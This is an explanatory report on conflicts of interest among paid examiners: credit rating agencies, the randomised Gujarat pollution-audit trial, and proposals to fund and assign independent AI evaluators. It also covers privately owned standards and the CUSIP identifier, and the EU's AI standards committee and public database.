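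Much of the demand for ratings came from regulation. Regulators let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, and they barred some investors from holding junk bonds. From the mid-1970s the SEC designated certain agencies "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations", and only their ratings counted for many of these rules. Ten agencies had this status in 2008, but Moody's, S&P and Fitch together had more than 90% of the market. Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, said that year that the SEC's approach had limited competition.

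Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, introduced the term "regulatory license" to explain why the agencies were thriving even though, in his view, their ratings had become much less informative. The agencies had failed to foresee several large defaults, and they often downgraded a borrower only after its troubles were public. He argued that issuers were paying for the legal privileges attached to a rating, since an AAA lets an insurer hold a bond even if the rating is uninformative. Thomas McGuire, a senior executive at Moody's, also blamed the rules that grant these privileges for a "chronic sickness" in his business.

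Ratings did carry some information. In a study Partnoy cites, 10% of the bonds Moody's rated Aaa, its top grade, defaulted between 1900 and 1943, compared with more than 40% of those rated Ba, just below investment grade. Partnoy objects that such figures make the agencies look better than they are, partly because a rating that merely follows bad news will still correlate with default, and partly because a downgrade makes borrowing more expensive and so helps cause the default.

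He proposed deleting ratings from the rules and using credit spreads instead. A credit spread is the extra interest investors demand for holding a bond rather than a safe government one. Nobody can buy a flattering spread from an agency, but spreads can jump in a panic, so a capital rule based on them could force banks to raise money just when that is hardest.

### Ratings before and after S&P changed who paid

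For four years, issuers paid Moody's for bond ratings while investors still paid S&P. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference to isolate the effect of who pays, comparing ratings of corporate bonds that were issued between 1971 and 1978 and rated by both agencies. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's for the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. An economic boom would not explain why S&P caught up, because it should have lifted Moody's ratings of those bonds too.

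Ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving it $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the new arrangement created a stronger conflict of interest, either because the bonds were likely to bring in higher fees or because their issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The increases could have been corrections if S&P had been too strict in general while investors were paying, but then its ratings of other bonds should have risen too. This is some of the best historical evidence on the issuer-pays model, although it covers only one agency in one decade.

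Having investors pay for ratings again wouldn't remove every bias. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, studied Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, and found that it tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An insurer that wants a high return may welcome a generous rating because it reduces the capital the insurer must hold against the bond. As long as the law favors highly rated bonds, investors can want inflated ratings as much as issuers do.

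### Whether a third agency made ratings worse

Many policymakers thought more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which expanded through mergers from 1997 and became a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare how Moody's and S&P behaved where the new competition was strong and where it was weak.

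They found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings where Fitch had gained more market share. A typical increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch higher rating, such as A instead of A−, for about one company in five. When they compared each company only with itself over time, the figure fell to about one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. Where Fitch's share was higher, ratings were also less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch's share was high.

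Becker and Milbourn's preferred explanation is reputation. An agency resists pleasing today's client to protect its future profits, and a rival reduces those profits. In the calculation from the first section, competition lowers *R*, the value of the reputation that a lenient examiner puts at risk. Competition could also raise *p*, the chance of losing a client after a harsh finding, because a disappointed issuer can go elsewhere. That matters less for ordinary corporate bonds, since Moody's and S&P rate essentially all the taxable ones sold publicly in the United States, whether the issuer pays or not. They can do this because companies publish their accounts.

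The result is disputed. Fitch did not expand into industries at random, and something about an industry may have both attracted Fitch and raised ratings. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out in several ways, including by predicting Fitch's later share of each industry from its share in 1995. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved industry effects differently, found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings, and concluded that competition does not inflate ratings. The evidence that competition damaged corporate ratings is therefore weaker than the evidence that the change of payer raised them. An extra competitor sometimes helps even in the ratings market. Becker and Milbourn cite a study of agencies that rate insurers, in which going from one agency to two improved the ratings.

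### Extra AAA for structured products

Issuers have more control over the ratings of structured products. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of loans or bonds that a bank divides into slices called tranches. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first, so the top tranche can be much safer than the loans or bonds in the pool. A rating agency's model estimates how large the top tranche can be and still qualify for AAA. The bank wants it as large as possible because investors accept the lowest interest rate on AAA debt.

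The bank could usually predict the rating by running the agency's own software before asking for one, and it could change the deal to get the rating it wanted. If it and the agency still disagreed, it could pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. The first agency could not easily publish an unsolicited rating, as it could for a corporate bond, because the information about the deal was private.

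Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, used data on 916 CDOs from a top rating agency to compare the AAA tranche implied by the agency's main model with the one the agency approved. The approved tranche was often larger. In a 2009 draft of the study, Griffin and Tang reported that 84% of the adjustments were upward and that adjustments added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share on average. The increases were largest for the deals that looked worst in the model. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6%, and the agency approved 69.4%. On a $1 billion deal, that is another $268 million of debt with the highest possible rating.

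An agency may have good reasons to depart from its model, such as an experienced manager or an insurer's guarantee on part of the pool. Griffin and Tang checked for these and found that they did not explain the adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments were also downgraded more severely later, and one would expect the opposite if the analysts had been adding useful knowledge. This doesn't prove that fees were the motive. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that there was no evidence of misconduct by its analysts, and an SEC examination of more than two million emails had produced only a few embarrassing ones. But an analyst can gradually give way to a client without writing anything incriminating.

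A second rating offered little protection. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of the same market, found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one of them. It also reports that the two agencies disagreed considerably about a typical CDO's risks, yet usually approved AAA tranches of identical size. It attributes the adjustments that brought the sizes into line to competitive pressure. If an agency relaxes its result to match a rival's, the two ratings are not independent checks.

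The main practical argument for issuer-pays is that everyone can see the ratings, including small investors who would never buy a subscription. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, also argues that issuer-pays gives a stronger and less biased signal than investor-paid or government-sponsored ratings would. It points out that even in the disrupted mortgage and CDO markets of 2008–09, higher ratings went with fewer defaults over ten years. This is good evidence that the ratings had value, but only as a ranking. An agency could rank every deal correctly and still rate all of them two notches too high. That error would matter for a capital rule, which fixes how much money a bank must set aside for a bond rated AAA.

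### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

Congress adopted much of Partnoy's remedy in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act began removing ratings from federal statutes and rules, and regulators may no longer require anyone to rely on them. *Let the Markets Fix the Ratings Agencies*, a commentary that favours deregulation, approves of this but complains that the SEC still recognises and inspects agencies, which may look like official approval of their work. Parsont, in *NRSRO Nullification*, considers a different weakness. The Act's stricter provisions bind only recognised agencies, so an agency could in principle escape them by giving up its recognition.

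Removing the legal references to ratings reduces the regulatory licence but may not end demand for ratings, because private contracts refer to them too. For example, a fund may promise its investors that it will buy only investment-grade bonds. The Act also restricted the other services an agency can sell to issuers it rates, but it still let issuers choose and pay the agency.

Congress came close to changing that in May 2010, when the Senate voted for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. Under the amendment, a board overseen by the SEC would have assigned a rating agency to each new structured product, though the issuer would still have paid for the rating. In the final Act, Congress instead ordered the SEC to study the idea and left it considerable discretion over whether to proceed. SEC staff reported in December 2012 and recommended a public roundtable.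 The SEC held one in 2013 but never adopted the scheme.

Central assignment lapsed after Congress left the decision to a regulator that had reasons to hesitate, and no vote or ruling rejected it on its merits. Critics had argued that rating agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to compete on quality, and that investors might mistake an assigned rating for a government endorsement. The board would also have needed a way to judge which agencies were accurate, which is slow when a bond may take ten years to default. Supporters had a plausible theory but no working example of such a system to answer these objections.

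### The trial in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally altered third-party auditors' incentives. They tested such a reform for pollution audits with the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulates about 20,000 industrial plants in western India.

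Since 1996, plants in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm that they choose and pay. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state pollution control board. The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors needed certification every two years and could lose it for a false report. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

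The system still worked badly. A plant could buy an audit for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300, and plants that disclosed a price paid about 24,000 on average. Honest measurement at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. The three-year limit didn't help much, presumably because a plant that had to drop one lenient auditor could hire another.

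The trial covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four elements:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. That was enough for proper measurements and a small profit.
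3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, with unannounced visits to the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant themselves, so they had no clients to win from the firms they checked.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees for each audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

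To measure accuracy, the researchers took the difference between an auditor's reading and the re-check for each pollutant and divided it by that pollutant's standard deviation, a measure of how much readings normally vary. They averaged the results for water and for air, and then averaged those two figures:

accuracy score = (average water difference + average air difference) ÷ 2

A score of zero meant the auditor's figures matched the re-check on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution.

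Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. The readings showed that the auditors' reports were badly wrong. For particles in chimney gases, auditors reported that 93% of these plants met the limit and put 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. If plants had been landing just under the limit because they were complying at the lowest cost, the colleges' readings should have clustered there too.

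Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings across all pollutants as compliant. Duflo and colleagues found that the new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just under the limit, but far fewer than before.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at once in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When working under the new system, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant complied. The difference therefore wasn't simply a result of better auditors volunteering for the new system, since firms that would file false reports for paying clients reported more honestly when the client had no say.

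About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants in the comparison group. Nearly all of this reduction came from water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The effect on air pollution was small and could have been due to chance. The size of the overall reduction depends partly on a few very dirty comparison plants, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings. They had reason to think those readings were genuine, because the plants had long records of violations.

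The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, many of which stayed above it. This fits the board's enforcement record, which gave the worst polluters the most to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or ordered the power cut off in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%. Duflo and colleagues estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

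### Why the trial cannot say which element did the work

Every plant under the new system received the whole package, so comparing the two groups measures only the combined effect. Testing every combination of four elements would have left about 30 plants in each of 16 groups, too few to measure the differences reliably.

There is also reason to doubt that each element would work on its own. Random assignment reduces *p*, because a plant can't dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report, but the auditor may still invent the figures if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement. A higher fee alone pays the auditor more for the same false report. Re-checks raise *q*, the chance of exposure, but an auditor who depends on plants for future work would still gain from being known as lenient. Even with random assignment and a good fee, a plant could offer a bribe, but the bribe has to be larger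 when the auditor expects a re-check and has well-paid work to lose.

Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. Duflo and colleagues treat this as evidence that the pay itself had an effect, though they note that they did not randomise it. Auditors also learned at that point how the researchers would score them, with their own first-year readings as the example. Some may have improved because they realised how visible their errors were, and making auditors aware of this would be much cheaper than paying a bonus.

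Late in the trial, auditors also reported more accurately at plants under the old system if the colleges had recently re-checked another of their clients in that group, apparently because they had learned that their work might be checked. Neither result shows what would happen if a regulator introduced accuracy pay or re-checks without assignment and central payment. A government that wants Gujarat's results has good reason to copy the whole package, because the trial doesn't prove that the cheapest part would work alone.

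The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the engineering colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. They suggest longer assignments where an examiner, such as a financial auditor, needs time to learn a client's affairs.

### Copying the design for AI

Two proposals would have a central body pay AI auditors and assign them to companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a federal clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit auditors and assign them to AI companies. It starts from the claim that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. This overlooks the public institutes and the outsiders who test released models uninvited, but company-selected vendors do have the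 same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a smaller role for government. Leading AI companies would pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which Koivula and Tlaie estimate at about $10 million to $50 million for each company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would provide the initial money. Capital spending is an awkward base for the charge because a developer that rents its computing power may have little of it.

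Each plan would stop an AI company from dismissing an evaluator over one unfavorable report. Neither has the full Gujarat design, which made participation compulsory and had an independent party repeat a sample of the auditors' work.

The voluntary element is a serious weakness because a company that expects a bad result has the most reason to stay out. Even in Gujarat, where a plant that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, about 30% of the plants in the trial didn't submit one in a given year. Duflo and colleagues suspect that these included especially dirty plants under the old system. An opt-in fee could still attract companies if customers, insurers or regulators treated the lack of an independent audit as a bad sign. Koivula and Tlaie hope that insurers will cut premiums for companies that undergo assessment, though they accept that this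 would need stronger liability laws.

#### Few assessed companies

A central fund protects evaluators from pressure by any one company better when many companies pay into it. If four AI companies each paid $10 million and a fifth paid $50 million, the fifth would supply more than half the money. Evaluators would have reason to worry about offending that company even without a contract with it, because it could threaten to leave the fund. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, as would an endowment large enough to cover several years, although somebody would have to provide the endowment first.

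Paying evaluators for accuracy also works less well when there are few evaluations. Suppose five companies each release four frontier models a year. Re-checking 20% of the evaluations would mean four re-checks, far too few to rank evaluators by accuracy. But a regulator with only 20 evaluations to oversee could afford to repeat part of every one, and evaluators who knew they would be re-checked would have less reason to risk an inaccurate report.

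But a re-check of an AI evaluation is harder to interpret. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same technology, but two competent evaluators can get different results from one model because they phrase questions differently or because one gives it better tools. If the bonus depended on agreement, evaluators might learn to predict each other's answers instead of looking for dangers that others had missed. The matching AAA tranches are a warning about such agreement. Accuracy pay would suit tests that somebody else can rerun exactly, but judgements about whether a company's safeguards are adequate would need a different kind of review.

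#### Few competent evaluators

The Gujarat trial had more willing auditors than it needed, but few organisations know how to test whether a frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon. If only three can do it, and one has staff who own shares in the assessed company, random assignment can only choose between the other two. Koivula and Tlaie note that such shareholdings are likely, because some people with the right skills come from AI companies and usually cannot sell their shares immediately.

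A clearinghouse could assign evaluators at random within each speciality, but it would find it hard to bar one for bad work if no replacement existed. Stable funding might draw in new firms over time, which is part of the case for both proposals. Strict accreditation could keep them out, so it matters when the requirements are introduced.

Koivula and Tlaie would also rotate assessors after a set period. Gujarat already had a rotation rule when its audits were failing, so rotation can't replace taking the choice of assessor away from the assessed company. Rotation is also more disruptive in AI, because a new evaluator must learn the model and the company's systems before it can find much. Assignments of two or three years would be more sensible than a new draw for every model.

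The shortage also makes the re-checker harder to find, because it should not compete for the same work and needs to be at least as skilled as the evaluators it checks. A public institute such as AISI or CAISI is the most obvious candidate, since neither needs fees from AI companies.

Having few evaluators might help, because examiners in a concentrated market can have more reason to protect their reputations, as Duflo and colleagues observe. Becker and Milbourn make a similar argument about rating agencies. But given recent American experience, Duflo and colleagues doubt that this incentive is enough without regulatory oversight.

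#### Confidential access

The colleges' inspectors could turn up at a factory and take their own sample, but an evaluator of an unreleased AI model usually sees only what the developer provides, which might be a few days' access to a version that later changes. Even if the developer cannot choose the evaluator and the fee comes from a pool, it could still limit an unwelcome evaluator's time, provide weaker tools or give an incomplete account of the safeguards.

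In this respect an unreleased model resembles a CDO more than a corporate bond. Moody's and S&P can rate a corporate bond without the issuer's consent because the accounts are public. Once a company has released a model, outsiders can also test it without the company's consent, and they can embarrass an evaluator that was too generous. They can't do this before release, when a finding could still change the decision to release the model.

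Koivula and Tlaie recognise that assessors need sufficient access, and suggest secure test environments, encrypted analysis and a protected channel for reporting interference. AISI's pilot of such an environment with Anthropic and OpenMined shows that the technical part is feasible. But secure technology only makes it safer for a company to grant access. If a reluctant company were assigned an evaluator, the evaluator would need a legal right to specified access for a specified time, and the re-checker would need the same right to the same version of the model.

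The clearinghouse must also assign auditors fairly. The Federation of American Scientists worries that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan influence, and it sees private auditors under federal oversight as a way for government to keep a useful role. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, and an administration that could influence the assignments would have a new way to reward or punish AI developers. Publishing the list of eligible evaluators in advance and drawing the assignments by public lottery would make interference easier to detect.

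Finally, an honest report has to reach someone who can act on it. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution under a board that could have their electricity disconnected. The clearinghouse would need a similar link to a regulator that could delay or restrict a model's release. Otherwise, it would have to rely on customers and investors to punish a bad result.

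## Privately owned standards and identifiers that the law requires

Gujarat's pollution board could stop factories from choosing their own auditors because it controlled the audit rules. A regulator has less freedom when a private organisation owns the rules. Lawmakers often refer to a technical standard that a private body wrote and sells, or they make companies report using a code that a private firm licenses. This gives the owner a stronger regulatory licence than the rating agencies had. A bond issuer could choose among several recognised agencies, but a company cannot comply with a named standard by buying a different one.

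### How a private document becomes unavoidable

In the United States, the usual method is incorporation by reference, in which a law names a standard and gives it legal force without printing the text. Philadelphia's law, for example, adopts the International Building Code, which belongs to a private body, the International Code Council. That code in turn refers to standards from ASTM, a non-profit that funds its work by selling and licensing them. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's case summary, *Am. Soc’y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards in dispute since the 2018 code incorporated them. Until the city adopts a newer code, builders there may need documents that ASTM has replaced.

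The European Union applies pressure less directly. The European Commission described the system in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Since 1985, EU product laws have set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The Commission requests these from recognised standards organisations, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. It reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning authorities treat its product as lawful unless someone shows otherwise.

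Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them must find its own way to prove that it meets the law. Under the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system may assess the system itself only if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. Otherwise, it must bring in an outside body. In *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) call these standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act. They interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, so this view also reflects that of the companies that will buy the standards.

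An identifier can become compulsory with much less ceremony. A regulator only has to add a box for it to a form.

### Who gains influence in standards bodies

Most of the experts who draft standards are paid for their time by outside employers. In *The New Global Rulers*, Büthe and Mattli (2011) asked whose views prevail when a single private body sets a global rule. They compared the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which set product standards, with the London-based International Accounting Standards Board. They also surveyed companies in the United States and Europe about their dealings with these bodies.

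European companies did better in product standards. They reach ISO and IEC through a single body in each country, such as DIN in Germany, which tells them about proposals early and argues for an agreed national position. The United States has hundreds of competing standards organisations and a weak umbrella body, so American companies tended to hear of proposals later, when they were harder to change. American companies had the advantage in accounting, where they had one established standard-setter at home and Europe's arrangements were fragmented.

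The reversal is good evidence against the simpler theories that the biggest economy gets its way or that the best technical argument prevails. Büthe and Mattli instead attribute influence to timely information and an effective voice, which national institutions provide when their structure fits that of the international body. One weakness is that surveys partly measure what companies believe about their own influence. But the mechanism is plausible, and even a dull technical choice matters because companies whose practice differs from the new standard must pay to switch.

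Outsiders can lose for the same reasons. A consumer group may hear about a draft late and have nobody free to attend the meetings. Tobacco is a well-known example. *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (Bialous and Yach, 2001) used the industry's internal documents to show that cigarette makers, working through their own research association, played a major part in producing the ISO methods for testing cigarettes. EU law later relied on ISO methods to enforce its limits on tar and nicotine. This evidence comes closer to Carpenter and Moss's idea of capture than a count of seats would, because the documents record what the industry was trying to do.

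### The dispute over access

For a long time people had to pay to read many of these rules. Carl Malamud, an American campaigner who runs the non-profit Public.Resource.Org, has spent years posting them online or suing to get them. With the Irish group Right to Know, he asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

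On 5 March 2024 the EU Court of Justice annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards form part of EU law through their legal effects and people must be able to find out what the law requires of them. The standards bodies pointed out the same day, in CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), that the court had not abolished copyright in the standards. According to Euronews (2024), they also argued that copyright may still limit what a person does with a document after receiving it.

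American courts reached a similar result through fair use, an exception to copyright. ASTM and two other standards organisations had sued Public.Resource.Org for posting standards that governments had incorporated into law. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that this non-commercial posting was fair use. The organisations' evidence of financial harm was weak, and ASTM's sales had risen over the roughly fifteen years of posting.

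In April 2026 another appeals court, in Philadelphia, found that UpCodes was likely to win on fair use. UpCodes is a for-profit start-up that lets anyone with an account read incorporated standards for free and charges for extra tools. It had copied whole documents, but the court accepted this because a person needs the whole document to comply. The ruling is provisional because the court was only deciding whether to stop the posting before trial. The judges said they couldn't tell what share of ASTM's income came from standards incorporated into law, but they accepted that a serious loss of income might discourage ASTM from writing new standards.

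That same month the EU court extended its reasoning to international standards. The case grew out of the cigarette tests, when a Dutch foundation against youth smoking wanted the national authority to enforce the emission limits. The EU directive relied on ISO documents to define how emissions are measured. IBF Solutions, a product safety consultancy, reports that people must have free and effective access to such standards. Clarke-Williams (2026), in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*, adds that the EU would be responsible for the costs. The European standards bodies welcomed the judgment because it again did not affect copyright (CEN-CENELEC, *CEN and CENELEC welcome Court of Justice judgment confirming the current approach*, 2026).

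They had some reason to be pleased. A right to read a standard is very useful to a citizen who wants to check a rule, but less useful to a small firm that wants to build a testing tool around the standard and distribute it, because the firm needs permission to copy. DIN, for example, lets people read harmonised standards on a screen but charges them to download or print.

### The defence that sales fund the work

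Standards bodies reply that somebody has to pay for meetings, editors and translation. CEN-CENELEC's policy guide (2017) describes copyright income as a main source of revenue for most members. While the first EU case was pending, European industry groups also warned that forced disclosure could make it difficult to reuse ISO and IEC text, as many European standards do, and weaken companies' reasons for taking part in standards work (BusinessEurope, 2023). ISO and IEC have sued the Commission, complaining among other things that it failed to consult them before disclosing their material (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025).

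So far there is little sign of the predicted damage. In KAN's *The end of the “paywall” for standards?*, the head of DIN's publishing arm says the ruling has not yet hurt its finances, partly because standards institutes interpret "access" narrowly. She adds that only 3,614 of the 24,982 European standards from CEN and CENELEC, about 14%, are harmonised. That share somewhat understates the risk, because companies have a stronger reason to buy a standard when the law rewards them for following it, so harmonised standards may well bring in more than 14% of the income. But if they do, much of the revenue comes from the standards' legal status, which gives the public a fair claim to set terms.

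The alternatives to sales have drawbacks too. Slovenia's government now partly funds its standards institute from taxes so that harmonised standards can be free. This is the cleanest solution, though it leaves the institute dependent on a ministry's budget. The British, French and Spanish bodies earn much of their money from certification and training, which gives them a financial interest in standards that require more of both. DIN stays out of certification to protect its position as a neutral moderator. It is trying "sponsored access" instead, in which a ministry or trade association pays for everyone to read a standard, but the sponsor will usually want that standard to spread.

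Of these, selling the documents may distort their contents least, because buyers have little say in what a finished standard contains. The objection to sales is that they keep people from reading the law.

### CUSIP: a number that the whole market uses

A CUSIP is the nine-character code that identifies an American or Canadian security, such as a company's shares or one of its bonds. The American Bankers Association (ABA), a trade group, owns the system. S&P ran it for the ABA for more than fifty years under the name CUSIP Global Services, until the data firm FactSet bought the business for $1.925 billion in 2022. The international code for an American security, its ISIN, contains the CUSIP, so a user who switches to ISINs still depends on the CUSIP system.

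Regulators helped make the number indispensable. For example, the SEC requires large American investment managers to list their holdings every quarter on Form 13F, with a CUSIP for each one. Since 2022 it has allowed managers to add an open identifier, but they must still give the CUSIP.

Issuers of securities pay to obtain a number. Financial firms also pay licence fees to keep and use the numbers in their own databases, even if they get them from a licensed data vendor. Fees vary with a firm's use. One of the few public prices comes from a European case. The European Commission suspected S&P, the only company that assigns American ISINs, of abusing its monopoly by charging too much for them. In November 2011 the Commission accepted S&P's promise to stop charging European banks for using the numbers, and to sell data vendors a basic daily feed for $15,000 a year. S&P admitted no breach.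 Its promise ran for five years and covered only Europe, so American firms continued to pay.

In March 2022 an American broker, Dinosaur Financial Group, and a Swiss fund manager sued the ABA, S&P, FactSet and CUSIP Global Services. They allege that the defendants have conspired for decades to eliminate competition and that the fees rest on "bogus and malleable" copyright claims, according to WatersTechnology, a trade publication. A judge later dismissed every claim except monopolisation (WatersTechnology's *Antitrust complaint against Cusip can go forward, SDNY judge rules*). She has since let the plaintiffs represent a class of paying users and sent the case to trial or settlement talks (WatersTechnology's *Federal court moves to certify class in Cusip antitrust suit*). The plaintiffs had proposed a class of firms that paid between March 2018 and March 2025. Certification means that the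 users have enough in common to sue together, but it does not settle whether the fees are unlawful.

#### Why a free rival did not displace it

An alternative is the Financial Instrument Global Identifier (FIGI), which began at Bloomberg, a seller of financial data. It now belongs to the Object Management Group, a standards consortium that offers it under an open licence. An incumbent with a free rival can charge customers no more than it would cost them to switch.

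For CUSIP even that limit is weak, because a firm can't save money by switching on its own. Suppose a firm pays $50,000 a year for its licence, and converting its systems to FIGI would cost $200,000 (both figures are invented). It would recover that cost in four years if the whole market switched too. But if it switched alone, it would still need the licence, because its trading partners and clearing houses use CUSIPs. So no firm would switch first, even if every firm preferred the free system.

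A regulator can break such a deadlock by requiring everyone to switch. Congress seemed to want something similar in the Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022, which told financial agencies to agree on common data standards that are, where practicable, non-proprietary or openly licensed. In August 2024 nine agencies proposed FIGI as the common identifier for securities, but they dropped it from their final rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 25 June 2026.

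Some of the objections to FIGI were substantive. Opponents said that its free data are too sparse to identify some securities without a paid subscription. Some also doubted whether the Object Management Group is really independent of Bloomberg, and argued that the government would be replacing one private firm's advantage with another's. The two sides also disagreed about FIGI's coverage of loans and municipal bonds. One security can have several FIGIs, depending on where it trades, and a FIGI stays the same after a merger or stock split, which supporters consider a strength and opponents a source of confusion. Firms also complained that they would have to run two systems, since they would still need CUSIPs to trade.

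Supporters replied that a free tool already matches one code to the other, that the long-term savings would exceed the cost, and that CUSIP's fees hurt smaller firms most. The agencies cited the "notable divergence" of views and left the matter for later rules. They also declined to make CUSIP a joint standard, but its owner loses nothing because the existing forms that use it stay the same.

Nobody has measured the cost of switching to another identifier, although this was the central question, and some commenters criticised the agencies for proposing a change without a cost-benefit analysis. Lock-in is still the most natural explanation for why an identifier with so many critics remained in use despite a law that favours open ones. It is harder to call this regulatory capture, because interested firms lobbied on both sides and the agencies' stated reason, that they needed more evidence,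 was true.

The same rule does adopt an open code for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier. Regulators had promoted that code after the 2008 financial crisis, when no private number for companies held a position like CUSIP's. The law also gave the agencies less choice, since it requires outright an openly licensed identifier for companies. Regulators are evidently best placed to insist on open terms before the market has settled on a supplier.

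### The EU's public database of AI systems

The AI Act makes public bodies responsible for one piece of infrastructure, a register of high-risk AI systems, which are systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring or policing. The Commission must set up and maintain the database with the member states. Providers must register most such systems before selling them, and public authorities must register when they use one. Most entries must be machine-readable and free for anyone to search.

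No private owner can charge a researcher for an entry or withhold permission to copy the register. If the Commission needs a contractor to run the software, it can replace that contractor and keep the records. These are considerable advantages over CUSIP, and they were easy to secure because legislators decided on them before anyone had built the register.

Public ownership doesn't make the entries accurate, because providers write their own, just as issuers describe their own securities. An official has to check the entries before anyone can rely on them. The Act also keeps entries on law enforcement, migration and border control in a section that only authorities can see, which hides some of the systems that outsiders would most like to examine.

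### The committee writing standards for the AI Act

The EU chose private standards to supply the substance of its rules for high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission asked it in 2023, and again in an amended request in 2025, for standards on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and whoever drafts the standard has a large part in deciding what that means. Unlike a decision about the thickness of a pipe, this one affects people's rights.

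#### Who sits on it

Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. The Commission disagrees, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

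Both counts could be correct. A group of 100 experts might include 40 who work for companies, 15 consultants and 45 from elsewhere. Business makes up 55% of that group if the consultants count as corporate, but 40% if they call themselves independent. The right figure depends on who the consultants' clients are, which the public can't find out. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations. The Commission says it doesn't hold this information either, though it relies on the questionnaire to answer its critics.

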